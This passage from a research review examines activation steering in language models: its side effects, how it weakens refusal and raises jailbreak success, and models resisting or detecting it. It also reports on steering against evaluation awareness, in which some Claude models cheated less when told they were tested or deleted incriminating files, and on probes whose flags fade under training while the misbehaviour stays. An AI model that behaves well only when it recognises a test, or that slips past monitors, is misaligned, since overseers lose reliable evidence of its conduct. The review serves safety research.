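They also ran the test in reverse, starting from a natural sequence of answer probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the curve more closely than a straight line did. For days of the week, their fit to the curve (R²) was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The fit was weakest for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. In a separate model that predicts video frames of a car climbing a hill, following the curve moved the car smoothly, while following the straight line blurred the car and then made it jump to its destination.

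These results are good evidence that the route through activation space affects what a model does, but weaker evidence that manifold steering would improve ordinary steering. Both paths start and end at the same natural activations, so a user who wants the model to answer "Thursday" could go straight to that endpoint with either method. Manifold steering's advantage is in the intermediate states, which matter more for adjusting a behaviour by degrees. Conventional steering can also overshoot the endpoint, which this comparison doesn't test.

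Wurgaft and colleagues had to know the order of the days or ages to fit their curves, and they measured only the next token. They did not test refusal or sycophancy, which have no obvious order and affect whole replies. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) addresses part of this problem by learning the curved set from the data without labels for each concept.

### What follows from leaving the natural range

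Natural activations are neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling a model. In the experiments by Shih and colleagues, copying in a natural activation did almost nothing, while a vector many times the size of the natural change worked. Leaving the natural range is still risky, because the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues describe may show their effects only in contexts nobody has tested. A developer who uses a large vector needs to test it in more contexts.

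Pushing activations outside the range the model reaches by itself is a more serious problem when researchers use steering to learn how the model behaves without it. Mishra and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic steered a Claude model to suppress its recognition of safety tests. Unsafe behaviour rose from near zero, reaching 8 per cent in one trial. This result alone cannot show whether the model behaves that way when it believes a situation is real, or whether the steering vector caused the behaviour in some other way. Researchers would also need to test the same model without steering, for example by using prompts that make it less likely to suspect a test.

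## What else changes when one behaviour is steered

Steering a model to be more concise may also make it sound less expert. Such side effects make steering harder to predict, because a vector can change the target behaviour exactly as intended while also changing others that nobody measured.

### A matrix of side effects

Researchers usually check a steering vector against a few other behaviours they choose. Ong and colleagues measured 67 behaviours at once in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. These cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety, and include asking clarifying questions, using analogies, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests.

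For each behaviour, they computed a difference-in-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at a middle layer. They kept a vector only if it reliably changed the target behaviour in the intended direction, which left 52, 52 and 47 vectors in the three models. They then steered with each vector on 96 prompts, 16 from each of six sets: ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. The variety matters because a change in refusal, for example, can appear only if a prompt gives the model a reason to refuse.

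A second model scored every reply from 1 to 4 on each of the 67 behaviours, and the researchers calculated an interventional slope for each pair of behaviours. Because some vectors can be applied more strongly than others, they multiplied each slope by the width of the range of strengths they had used. They put the results in a matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. For example, if a slope is 5 points per unit of strength and the strengths run from −0.02 to 0.02, the entry is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 points. Each model's matrix required about 128,000 replies.

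Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, about twice the smallest effect the design could detect. The largest effect in Gemma 3 4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model volunteer more suggestions. In the same model, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed nine.

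One pattern accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation in each matrix. It ranges from volunteering suggestions, giving examples and building up explanations in stages to giving short, punchy answers. Many vectors shift the model's replies along this range, whatever they are meant to do. Reply length explains at most 19 per cent of the measured effects, so the pattern is more than a judge's preference for long answers. About half of the significant effects remain largely unchanged when the pattern is removed, so a developer who watches only for longer or shorter answers will miss many of them.

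The measurements are repeatable. Matrices built from two separate halves of the prompts had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, and a judge from another model family ranked replies much as the main judge did. But when one of the researchers rated replies without seeing the main judge's scores, the two rankings met the study's standard for agreement on only four of 15 behaviours.

### Effects with opposite signs in the two directions

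Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. In the three models, 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affect each other have effects with opposite signs like this (39, 95 and 53 pairs). This is unlikely to be due to chance, because when Ong and colleagues repeatedly split the prompts at random, both effects kept their signs in both halves for 95 to 100 per cent of these pairs.

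This is a problem for a common shortcut, which is to estimate side effects from the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. Cosine similarity is symmetric:

cos(v_A, v_B) = cos(v_B, v_A)

Any symmetric measure predicts the same sign for the effect of behaviour A on behaviour B as for the effect of B on A. If the true signs differ, one of the two predictions must be wrong. The signs differ in 18 to 26 per cent of mutually coupled pairs, so a symmetric measure must get at least 9 to 13 per cent of the signs across all mutually coupled pairs wrong.

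That limit still allows about 90 per cent accuracy, so asymmetry explains only part of why cosine similarity does badly. On behaviours left out of the fitting, cosine similarity accounted for 1 to 19 per cent of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements accounted for 23 per cent. A deeper problem is that cosine similarity compares two vectors a researcher might add to the model, whereas a side effect depends on how the later layers process the added vector.

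A small example shows how the asymmetry can arise. Suppose that v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1), and that the later layers produce the two behaviours from an activation (h₁, h₂) as follows:

A = h₁ − 0.5h₂

B = 0.5h₁ + h₂

Steering by 1 along v_A raises behaviour A by 1 and behaviour B by 0.5. Steering by 1 along v_B raises B by 1 but lowers A by 0.5. These side effects occur even though the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0, which would suggest that neither affects the other behaviour.

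### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' forecasting method represents the steered behaviour by its steering vector and the affected behaviour by a probe, so a forecast for A on B can differ from one for B on A:

1. Collect between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary replies from the unsteered model. Record the activations at the layer where steering would take place and at a layer four or five further on, and have the judge score each reply on all 67 behaviours.
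2. For each behaviour j, fit a linear probe r_j that predicts the judge's score from the activation at the later layer.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the activation at the later layer from the one at the earlier layer.
4. For a steering vector v_i, calculate Wv_i, the change that the vector should cause by the time it reaches the later layer.
5. Multiply this change by the probe, entry by entry, and add up the results. The forecast is Wv_i · r_j. A positive value means that steering towards i should increase j, and a larger value means a stronger effect.

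In the small example, the probe for B is (0.5, 1). If the layers in between leave activations unchanged, the forecast for steering along v_A is 0.5, which is correct. If they turn (1, 0) into (0.8, −0.6), the forecast becomes 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The matrix W can therefore reverse the sign of a prediction based on the vector and the probe alone.

To test the method, the researchers forecast each behaviour's side effects without using the side effects measured for that behaviour. They flagged the tenth of effects they forecast to be largest. The forecast sign was right for 68, 78 and 71 per cent of the flagged effects in the three models, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. When a flagged effect was also among the largest tenth of measured effects, the forecast sign was right at least 90 per cent of the time. But the researchers flagged only about a fifth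 of those largest measured effects.

The forecasts improve on cosine similarity more clearly in ranking side effects than in predicting their signs. Cosine similarity was right about 66, 75 and 67 per cent of the signs it flagged, and the differences between the methods are within the margin of error. The forecasts' rankings of all of a new vector's side effects, from most negative to most positive, had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured order, against 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. These figures cover behaviours that the probes could read reliably. Across all 67 behaviours, the forecasts' correlations were 0.22 to 0.30.

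The method is worse at predicting the size of side effects. Some behaviours are easy to disturb with any vector, so ranking behaviours by their average response to other vectors finds the largest side effects more often than the forecasts do. However, that ranking requires a matrix of steering results. Better forecasts would mostly need better probes, since replacing the predicted change in the activations with the real change from a steered run brought little improvement.

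The method uses only unsteered text, with one small exception. The regression for W has one adjustable setting, a penalty on large weights, which the researchers chose using the measured side effects of the other behaviours. With the penalty fixed in advance, the ranking correlation fell to 0.27 and 0.33 in the two Gemma models and stayed at 0.35 in Qwen.

### What the forecasts imply for Lucas's argument

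The probes and the matrix W come from unsteered runs, and together they predict the sign of a side effect better than guessing. So the strongest version of Lucas's claim, that relationships observed under one policy carry no information about the effects of another, is false for frozen language models. This doesn't refute Lucas on economies, because people, unlike a frozen model, can revise their behaviour in response to a new policy.

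Ordinary replies would be a poor guide to the side effects of steering, even if a researcher noted which behaviours tend to occur together in them. In unsteered text, the main pattern among the 67 behaviours explained only 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in their scores, and its rank correlation with the main pattern under steering was only 0.05 to 0.27. Steering therefore ties together behaviours that otherwise vary more independently. The forecasts probably do better because they follow an activation through the model to the point where it affects the behaviour.

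Even so, these side effects do not meet the standard for a modest intervention, because the forecasts give only their direction and a rough ranking. A developer can use the forecasts to decide which behaviours to test first, but measured effects are more informative. For new vectors, copying the side effects of the most similar vector already tested gave ranking correlations of 0.47 to 0.52, clearly better than the forecasts.

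### Concepts that look separate until someone steers them

Each feature in a sparse autoencoder is supposed to represent one concept, so steering with a feature might be expected to avoid side effects. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this with artificial sentences that varied in voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment and subject area. They controlled how often two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They trained autoencoders on activations from Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B, and found that most features responded to only one concept.

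Steering gave different results. For each concept, they strengthened the feature with the greatest estimated influence on it, then used probes on the model's last layer to measure changes in every concept. Their selectivity score divides the change in the target by the total change in unrelated concepts. The average score in Gemma was 0.25 to 0.32. A score of 0.25 means the unrelated changes add up to four times the intended one. When the target is a tense, the other concepts have nine possible values in total, so at this score each value changes on average almost half as much as the target.

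These side effects were about as common when the correlation between two concepts in the autoencoder's training sentences was 0.1 as when it was 0.9. Less correlated training data would therefore not have prevented them. A feature can detect one concept in a sentence and still influence several others further on.

In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, steering with two features at once changed a concept by almost exactly the sum of the separate changes (R² of 0.93 to 1.00). The steering version of McKay and Wolf's method depends on effects adding up like this. But those experiments measured probe readings in small models, and effects on whole replies may not add up as closely.

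Fine-tuning may make side effects worse. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against social bias in models before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs as intended, but afterwards it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. An overall score did not show this difference. The paper suggests that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours overlap more. Because the assistants people use are fine-tuned, a vector tested on a pretrained model needs retesting on the fine-tuned one before anyone relies on it.

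### Loss of refusal

A change in refusal can be dangerous even if it is small on average. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness. They measured the share of unsafe answers to 100 harmful requests, both as written and inside simple jailbreak prompts. Depending on the trait, steering raised that share by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without jailbreaks, the change was usually less than 15 points.

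The meaning of a trait did not reliably predict its effect on safety. Steering towards sycophancy generally made the models less safe, but steering towards coordinating with other AIs made them safer. A vector's overlap with the refusal direction seemed to be a much better predictor, and vectors that pointed away from that direction weakened refusal. For one type of jailbreak, this overlap explained 85 to 91 per cent of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but only 2 per cent in the smallest.

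Li and colleagues then removed the overlapping part from each vector. This shrank the changes in safety by only 11 to 25 per cent on average, depending on the model. The changes should have nearly disappeared if the overlap had caused most of the effect. Removing it therefore achieved less than expected from the strong correlation between overlap and harm. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves several directions, or that later layers rebuild the removed part.

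Ong and colleagues found no useful relationship between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. Across about 50 vectors in each model, the correlation was −0.22 to −0.11, and a safety check based on similarity would need a clearly positive one. The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues used plainly harmful requests and jailbreaks, built their vectors from multiple-choice answers, and steered in layers where those vectors had strong effects. Ong and colleagues scored how strictly the model refused on a mixture of prompts, many of them harmless. In either case, low similarity to the refusal direction is not good evidence that a vector is safe.

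Steering vectors built for practical purposes can also weaken refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors for producing JSON, or for making a model more willing to help with harmless requests, made jailbreaks substantially more successful. They did this partly by making the usual opening words of a refusal less likely.

### Why random directions seem both harmless and harmful

A large enough push in any direction might weaken refusal, whatever concept the vector represents. Steering along random directions can test this. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models along 1,000 random directions on 100 harmful requests, all of which the unsteered models refused. The average rate of harmful answers was 4.6 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B. Across all their models and prompts, it ranged from 1 to 13 per cent.

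Steering Llama with features from a sparse autoencoder produced harmful answers about as often as steering it with random directions. Of 1,000 features, 817 led to a harmful answer to at least one of 100 requests, and some of these represented harmless ideas such as brand identity. The worst feature led to harmful answers to 35 requests. A feature that broke refusal for one type of request often had no such effect on another, so testing a feature on a few requests would not show that it was safe.

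Ong and colleagues also ran a random control, which moved the judged scores by only about 0.007 points at 7.5 times the usual strength. This may not contradict the other result, because the two experiments used different strengths and measures.

Both studies express strength relative to the average length of an activation. Ong and colleagues most often used 0.02 in Gemma 3 4B, and 7.5 times that is 0.15. Korznikov and colleagues used 0.5 to 0.75 in their main tests. If the control was run on Gemma 3 4B, Korznikov and colleagues' random vectors were three to five times as long as the control's. Strength matters in some models. On a single request, steering Llama with random vectors produced harmful answers 18 per cent of the time at the greatest strength tested, well above its average in the main test.

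But that strength is close to normal practice for at least one model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the ordinary vectors in Ong and colleagues' matrix needed strengths of 0.3 to 0.8 to work over their full range. Korznikov and colleagues used random vectors at 0.5 in the same model and found harmful answers in nearly 4 per cent of cases.

The choice of measure could hide an effect of this size. Suppose random steering turns 4 per cent of refusals into full compliance, and each change lowers the refusal score from 4 to 1. The average score on harmful requests then falls by 0.04 × 3 = 0.12. If harmful requests make up a sixth of the prompts, the average over all prompts falls by only 0.02, well below the smallest change the matrix could detect, which is 0.10 to 0.12 points. Vectors that make refusal stricter would also cancel some of the fall in the average score, but they could not lower a rate of harmful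 answers that starts at zero.

The control was also small, with six matrix entries and one random seed, while Korznikov and colleagues tried 1,000 directions. The two results are compatible because random steering can leave average behaviour almost unchanged and still cause rare, serious failures. Working out how much of the difference comes from strength and how much from the measure would require applying both measures to the same replies.

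Random damage does not fully explain unsafe steering. Li and colleagues found increases of up to 57 points, far larger than the average effect of a random direction, though jailbreak prompts contributed to these increases. A fair test of whether a vector's concept matters would compare the vector with random vectors of the same length on the same requests.

### Broad harm from narrow steering

Steering a model towards a narrow fault can also make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code had this effect, which they called emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found a similar effect with steering vectors derived from such training. The table shows the percentage of requests in one safety benchmark that received a coherent, harmful answer.

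| Model | Unmodified | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

In all six models, steering caused more harm than the fine-tuning that produced the vectors. When steered, Qwen 3.5 27B gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of the two benchmarks, including fraud, disinformation and malware. Vectors from training on bad medical, financial and sports advice also increased harmful answers. Vectors from training on secure code caused no comparable rise, so the effect depends on the vector's content.

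The rate of harmful answers rose and then fell as steering became stronger. In one series of tests on the 27B model, it went from 0.32 per cent under weak steering to 37.38 per cent, then fell to 12.78 per cent and finally to zero. At the greatest strength, only four of 313 replies were coherent enough to count, so the fall did not make the model safe to use. A developer who tested only weak and very strong steering would have seen almost no harmful answers.

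"Misalignment" may be too broad a word for Cao and colleagues' results. The benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so a high score shows that the model agrees to help with them. In Betley and colleagues' work, models could still refuse direct harmful requests while giving disturbing answers to open questions about power or society. Cao and colleagues' results are strong evidence that a narrow vector can weaken refusal across many subjects, but weaker evidence that it gives the model bad aims in general.

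### Removing the part that weakens refusal

If only part of a steering vector damages safety, developers could remove that part and keep the rest. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, searched each vector for a single direction whose removal would make the model refuse harmful requests again. They limited how much the removal could weaken the vector's intended effect or cause new refusals of harmless requests.

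They tried this on vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction from people), power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, averaged across the three behaviours and seven test conditions. Six of the conditions used jailbreaks.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
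| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Vector without the refusal direction | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Vector without the learned direction | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing the standard refusal direction from the vectors reduced the added risk only a little in two of the models, as Li and colleagues had also found. Removing the learned direction eliminated nearly all of the added risk, including for three types of jailbreak that the search had not used. The vectors then had 105, 88 and 113 per cent of their original intended effect on average, although in Qwen 14B they had only about 75 per cent when steering towards the behaviour. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by at most about four percentage points compared with the original vectors.

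For these behaviours, the harmful part can therefore be largely separated out, but removing it can cause other problems. In a test on Llama, dropping the limit on false refusals raised false refusals by 13 percentage points over the unsteered model. Dropping both limits raised them by 50 points and reversed the intended effect. Removing two directions instead of one from Qwen 7B's power-seeking vector improved safety slightly, but cut the intended effect by more than half.

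In both Qwen models, the cleaned vectors made unsafe answers rarer than they were without steering. The vectors therefore still have a side effect on refusal, although most developers would welcome it. The search protects only the behaviours its limits cover, so a vector cleaned by Li and Kasneci's method could still make a model less thorough or less willing to admit uncertainty. A developer would have to test for those changes separately.

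## Whether models detect or counteract steering

A frozen model cannot learn from being steered, but it may still respond to steering while it writes a reply. If the altered activations or its own text contain a sign that something is wrong, it might change what it writes and undo part of the intended effect. This is the closest match to Lucas's argument when the weights are fixed, because the effect of the intervention would depend on how the model reacts to it, although the model can only react in ways it learned in training.

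### Recovery in the middle of a reply

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, looked for such reactions by steering models towards irrelevant subjects. They asked 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and strengthened an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature at every token of the reply. A second model split each reply into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt out of 100. The researchers set the strength for each feature so that a model's first attempts averaged about 30.

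In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked how to calculate probability while being steered towards body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The score rose from 0 for the first attempt to 75 for the second, even though the steering was still active. The second attempt did contain a stray reference to optics.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of about 4,900 steered replies and recovered, meaning its last attempt was better than its first, in 3.8 per cent. The other four models, Llama 3.1 8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2, restarted in at most 1.2 per cent of replies and recovered in less than 1 per cent. None of the models restarted in 7,892 replies without steering. The effect does not depend on autoencoder features, since the 70B model still recovered in 3.6 per cent of replies when steered with vectors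 built from Wikipedia articles.

Recovery was therefore rare even in the model that recovered most often. The comparison is also weak evidence that size matters, because only one model was large and the researchers steered it earlier, 41 per cent of the way through its layers compared with about 60 per cent in the three smallest models. This left more layers to correct the disturbance. They chose this layer partly because recovery was easier to see there.

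The measure also misses any recovery without an explicit restart. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader judge that looked for gradual returns to the subject, but dropped it because it was unreliable. A human rater gave an average of 3.3 to replies that the judge had scored at least 8 out of 10 for recovery.

### What triggers the recovery

A model might restart its answer because it detects the steering vector or because it reads what it has just written. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic replies and gave them to the unsteered 70B model as the start of its reply. It restarted 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of the time, and about 95 per cent of its restarts improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model restarted only 2 to 3 per cent of the time, and about half of its restarts helped. Off-topic text alone can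 therefore cause a restart, and steering seems to make recovery harder.

A second control examined how the model stays on the subject after it restarts. The researchers scored three kinds of steered text, using 447 successful recoveries:

- With no earlier text to build on, the steered model scored 8.7.
- After a passage of on-topic text written without steering, it scored 30.4.
- The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5.

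Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may guide the model better than ordinary on-topic text, or from a mechanism inside the model that counteracts the vector. Selection could also explain some of the improvement, because the third group comes from replies in which the model had already recovered, while the second includes continuations that went badly.

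Some evidence suggests that internal activity contributes to restarts. Twenty-six features differed in activity between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting these features to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while the rate was 4.2 per cent when random features of similar activity were set to zero. But about half of the 26 were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, so they are not simply detectors of lost focus. A repeat on 20 new questions was too small to add much, with 12 recoveries in 239 replies when the features were left alone and seven to nine in similar numbers of replies when they were set to zero.

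A prompt had a much larger effect. When McKenzie and colleagues told the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, its recovery rate rose from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. A developer who measured steering without that instruction would overestimate the effect of steering on a model that had the instruction. Training Llama 3.1 8B on written examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

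These results may not apply to the kinds of steering that matter most for safety. McKenzie and colleagues preferred features for concrete subjects because models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal. Text about body positions is clearly out of place in an answer about probability, but a reply steered towards agreeing with the user may not look like a mistake. The study did not test steering towards honesty, harmful content or recognition of safety tests.

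### The Gemma 3 size comparison

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* based its prediction partly on a small experiment with Google's Gemma 3 models. The author asked models of several sizes what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon) while steering them. To make the steering vector, the author subtracted the activation for "hawk" from the activation for "owl" in a sentence about the caracara. At each steering strength, the author recorded how often replies contained "owl" and how well the model did on five simple coding problems.

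The smaller models gave the wrong answer at strengths that left much of their coding ability intact, while the larger ones became incoherent before they said "owl". The three smallest models showed a similar pattern on two more questions, about a capital city and a planet, with a narrower range of usable strengths in the larger models.

This pattern could appear even if larger models don't resist steering. Suppose a small and a large model have the same interventional slope, with each unit of strength raising the log-odds of "owl" over "falcon" by 1. If the small model starts at −2 and the large one at −6 because it has learned the fact better, the small model switches at a strength of 2 and the large one at 6. At a strength of 6, the large model's text may already be incoherent.

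Commenters objected that the experiment used the simplest form of steering, and recommended intervening at more layers and asking more varied questions. One had developed a different method, based on the structure of the model's weights, and found that its effect did not clearly weaken from the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model to the 12-billion-parameter one. The author replied that specific false facts are probably unusually hard to steer towards, but was still worried by the difference between model sizes.

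Another commenter wondered whether Google had made its open models hard to steer for safety reasons. That would be adaptation in Lucas's sense. Nobody offered evidence that Google had done this, and the author thought it unlikely because Google releases Gemma for research that includes steering.

### Whether a model can report steering

A model might also detect a steering vector before it has written anything unusual. In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added vectors for particular concepts to Claude models and tested whether the models could tell. According to *Steering Awareness* (2025), they detected the vectors unreliably. Any such test needs to measure false alarms as well as hits, since a model that always claims to be steered would catch every case.

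Training can make models much more reliable at detecting steering. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes work by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models to report steering. Their models detected up to 95.5 per cent of vectors for concepts left out of training and named the concept in 71.2 per cent of cases, with no false alarms.

Researchers disagree about what the untrained models detect. Vogel repeated Lindsey's test on an open Qwen model and found that the model's answer depended largely on how the prompt framed the question. Lederman and Mahowald investigated whether models report that something is odd simply because steering makes the prompt look unusual to them. They also found that models could often tell that something was wrong but made up the concept involved.

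*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) tested this more directly by requiring models to distinguish a change to their activations from a change to the input text. Models that had passed a simpler two-option test failed this one, however the prompt was worded. Their success on the simpler test could therefore reflect a general sensitivity to irregularities.

Whether a model can identify a steering vector matters for claims that models observe their own internal states, but it matters less for control. A model could change its behaviour after detecting something odd without identifying the vector. It could also correctly report the vector and still do what the vector pushes it to do. To find out whether detection weakens steering, researchers would have to measure the interventional slope before and after training a model to detect steering.

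### Steering against evaluation awareness

The most important practical use of steering is to suppress evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, developers may release it believing it is safer than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that suggests this concern is realistic. One sentence telling Claude Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its rate of cheating on a task from 34 to 7 per cent. The same sentence had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The result comes from one artificial task, and peralice calls it tentative.

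For Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers chose ten sparse-autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and made four more vectors from pairs of prompts. One pair contrasted an assistant undergoing testing with an assistant having a conversation. The researchers steered the model away from each vector at every token, choosing strengths by trial and error to get large effects without garbled text.

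The main test contained 100 invented situations in which the model could do something unethical, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test more than 80 per cent of the time and never took the unethical action. Steering with any of the vectors made these remarks less common. Some vectors led the model to take the unethical action in up to 8 or 9 per cent of situations, though for most the rate was 5 per cent or less. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical action in about 11 per cent of situations without steering.

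Steering with ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones caused no misaligned actions. This control matters because random steering can weaken refusal in other models. The control is less useful for the four vectors made from prompts, because Anthropic did not adjust them to the same length. In one reply, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, and the researchers thought steering might have damaged its reasoning.

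With steering, misaligned actions rose from zero to a few per cent in 50 situations that invited the model to sabotage research, but stayed at zero in a test about financial crime. An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to steering, and on the main test it sometimes behaved worse than Claude Sonnet 4. A slope measured on one test or version would therefore not have predicted the effect on the others.

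### The system cards of 2026

Anthropic was still using steering to suppress evaluation awareness in early 2026, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on the results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the main finding, that this steering modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts. Mowshowitz adds that steering made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on its unspoken recognition of them.

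In April, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview reported similar results from an early version of that model. The researchers applied three vectors at every layer, at about a tenth of the typical activation length, which was roughly the strongest they could use without producing strange output. All three reduced remarks about testing and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse. Effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Control vectors, made from pairs such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, had smaller or insignificant effects.

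Later evidence is thinner. The section on model internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no steering against evaluation awareness, though this doesn't mean steering had failed. It instead used a method that translates activations into written descriptions. These suggested that the model sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it and behaved well. In other cases, it seemed to think the situation was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Suppressing recognition might therefore improve behaviour in some situations and worsen it in others, and an average would hide both effects.

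*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 means that the internal readings connect the awareness to a particular choice. cheema argues that the model's system card gives little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

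The 2026 cards thus show that steering still changed behaviour in April, but not that it removed the model's recognition of tests. Unless we know how often steering removes recognition, a small rise in bad behaviour doesn't show how often a model would misbehave in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real situations but never in a test it recognises. If steering removes recognition in 30 per cent of tests, the model will misbehave in 3 per cent of tests. A second model that misbehaves in only 3 per cent of real situations will give the same result if steering removes recognition in every test.

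Developers could test the method on a model they have trained to misbehave at a known rate when it believes a situation is real. If the true rate is 10 per cent and steering reveals only 3 per cent, the method is missing most of the misbehaviour. Developers can't make this comparison with ordinary models because they don't know the true rate. However, steering might work differently on a model trained in this way.

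### Adaptation or redundancy

A model might resist steering because it has adapted to it, or only because it has several ways of computing the same result. McKenzie and colleagues mention the Hydra effect, a form of self-repair in which later layers compensate when researchers remove an earlier one. Such redundancy would weaken steering without making its effect depend on the policy.

The present evidence fits redundancy and general error correction better than adaptation to steering. The unsteered Llama model corrected off-topic text more often than the steered one, which suggests an ordinary ability to notice mistakes. The Gemma 3 results could come from more redundant recall of facts or from greater initial confidence. Neither study shows that developers' use of steering changed the models' weights.

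An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing whether a model encounters steering in training:

1. Make three copies of a model and train them on the same tasks for the same number of steps.
2. Train the first copy normally. During the second copy's training, add steering vectors for a range of concepts while still rewarding correct answers. During the third's, add random vectors of the same length.
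3. Freeze the weights and steer all three copies with vectors for new concepts. Measure the effect on the first token of the reply, before the model can react to its own text, and then on the whole reply.
4. Repeat the measurements with random vectors and with a layer removed, to see how well each copy handles other kinds of damage.

If the original model's redundancy explains the resistance, all three copies should respond similarly to steering. If training with any disturbance builds redundancy, the second and third copies should both become more resistant to steering and to other kinds of damage. If the second copy adapts specifically to steering, it should resist steering vectors better than the third, with a smaller advantage against random vectors or a missing layer.

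Researchers could then vary the share of training that includes steering. If the interventional slope was 0.20 with no steering in training, 0.15 when a tenth of training included it, and 0.05 when half did, the slope would depend on the training rule, as θ depends on λ in Lucas's equations. McKenzie and colleagues did not steer the model during their fine-tuning experiment, and they list training under active steering as a question for future work.

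## Whether the relationship survives being used in training

Training is a harder test of a direction than steering because it changes the weights that produce the relationship between a reading and a behaviour. A developer who rewards low readings changes the policy rule in Lucas's sense, so a slope measured before training may no longer hold. For example, a monitor's signal can fade while the behaviour remains.

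### A falling flag rate

Suppose a model invents facts in 40 per cent of its replies, and a probe catches 90 per cent of those replies with no false alarms. The probe then flags 0.4 × 0.9 = 36 per cent of all replies. A developer trains the model with a penalty for flagged replies, and afterwards the probe flags 9 per cent of all replies.

The flag rate is the share of replies with invented facts multiplied by the share of those that the probe catches. Many combinations give 9 per cent:

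| | Replies with invented facts | Share of these that the probe catches | Replies flagged | Unflagged replies with invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 90% | 36% | 6% |
| After, if the behaviour fell | 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| After, if both fell | 20% | 45% | 9% | 12% |
| After, if only the probe got worse | 40% | 22.5% | 9% | 34% |

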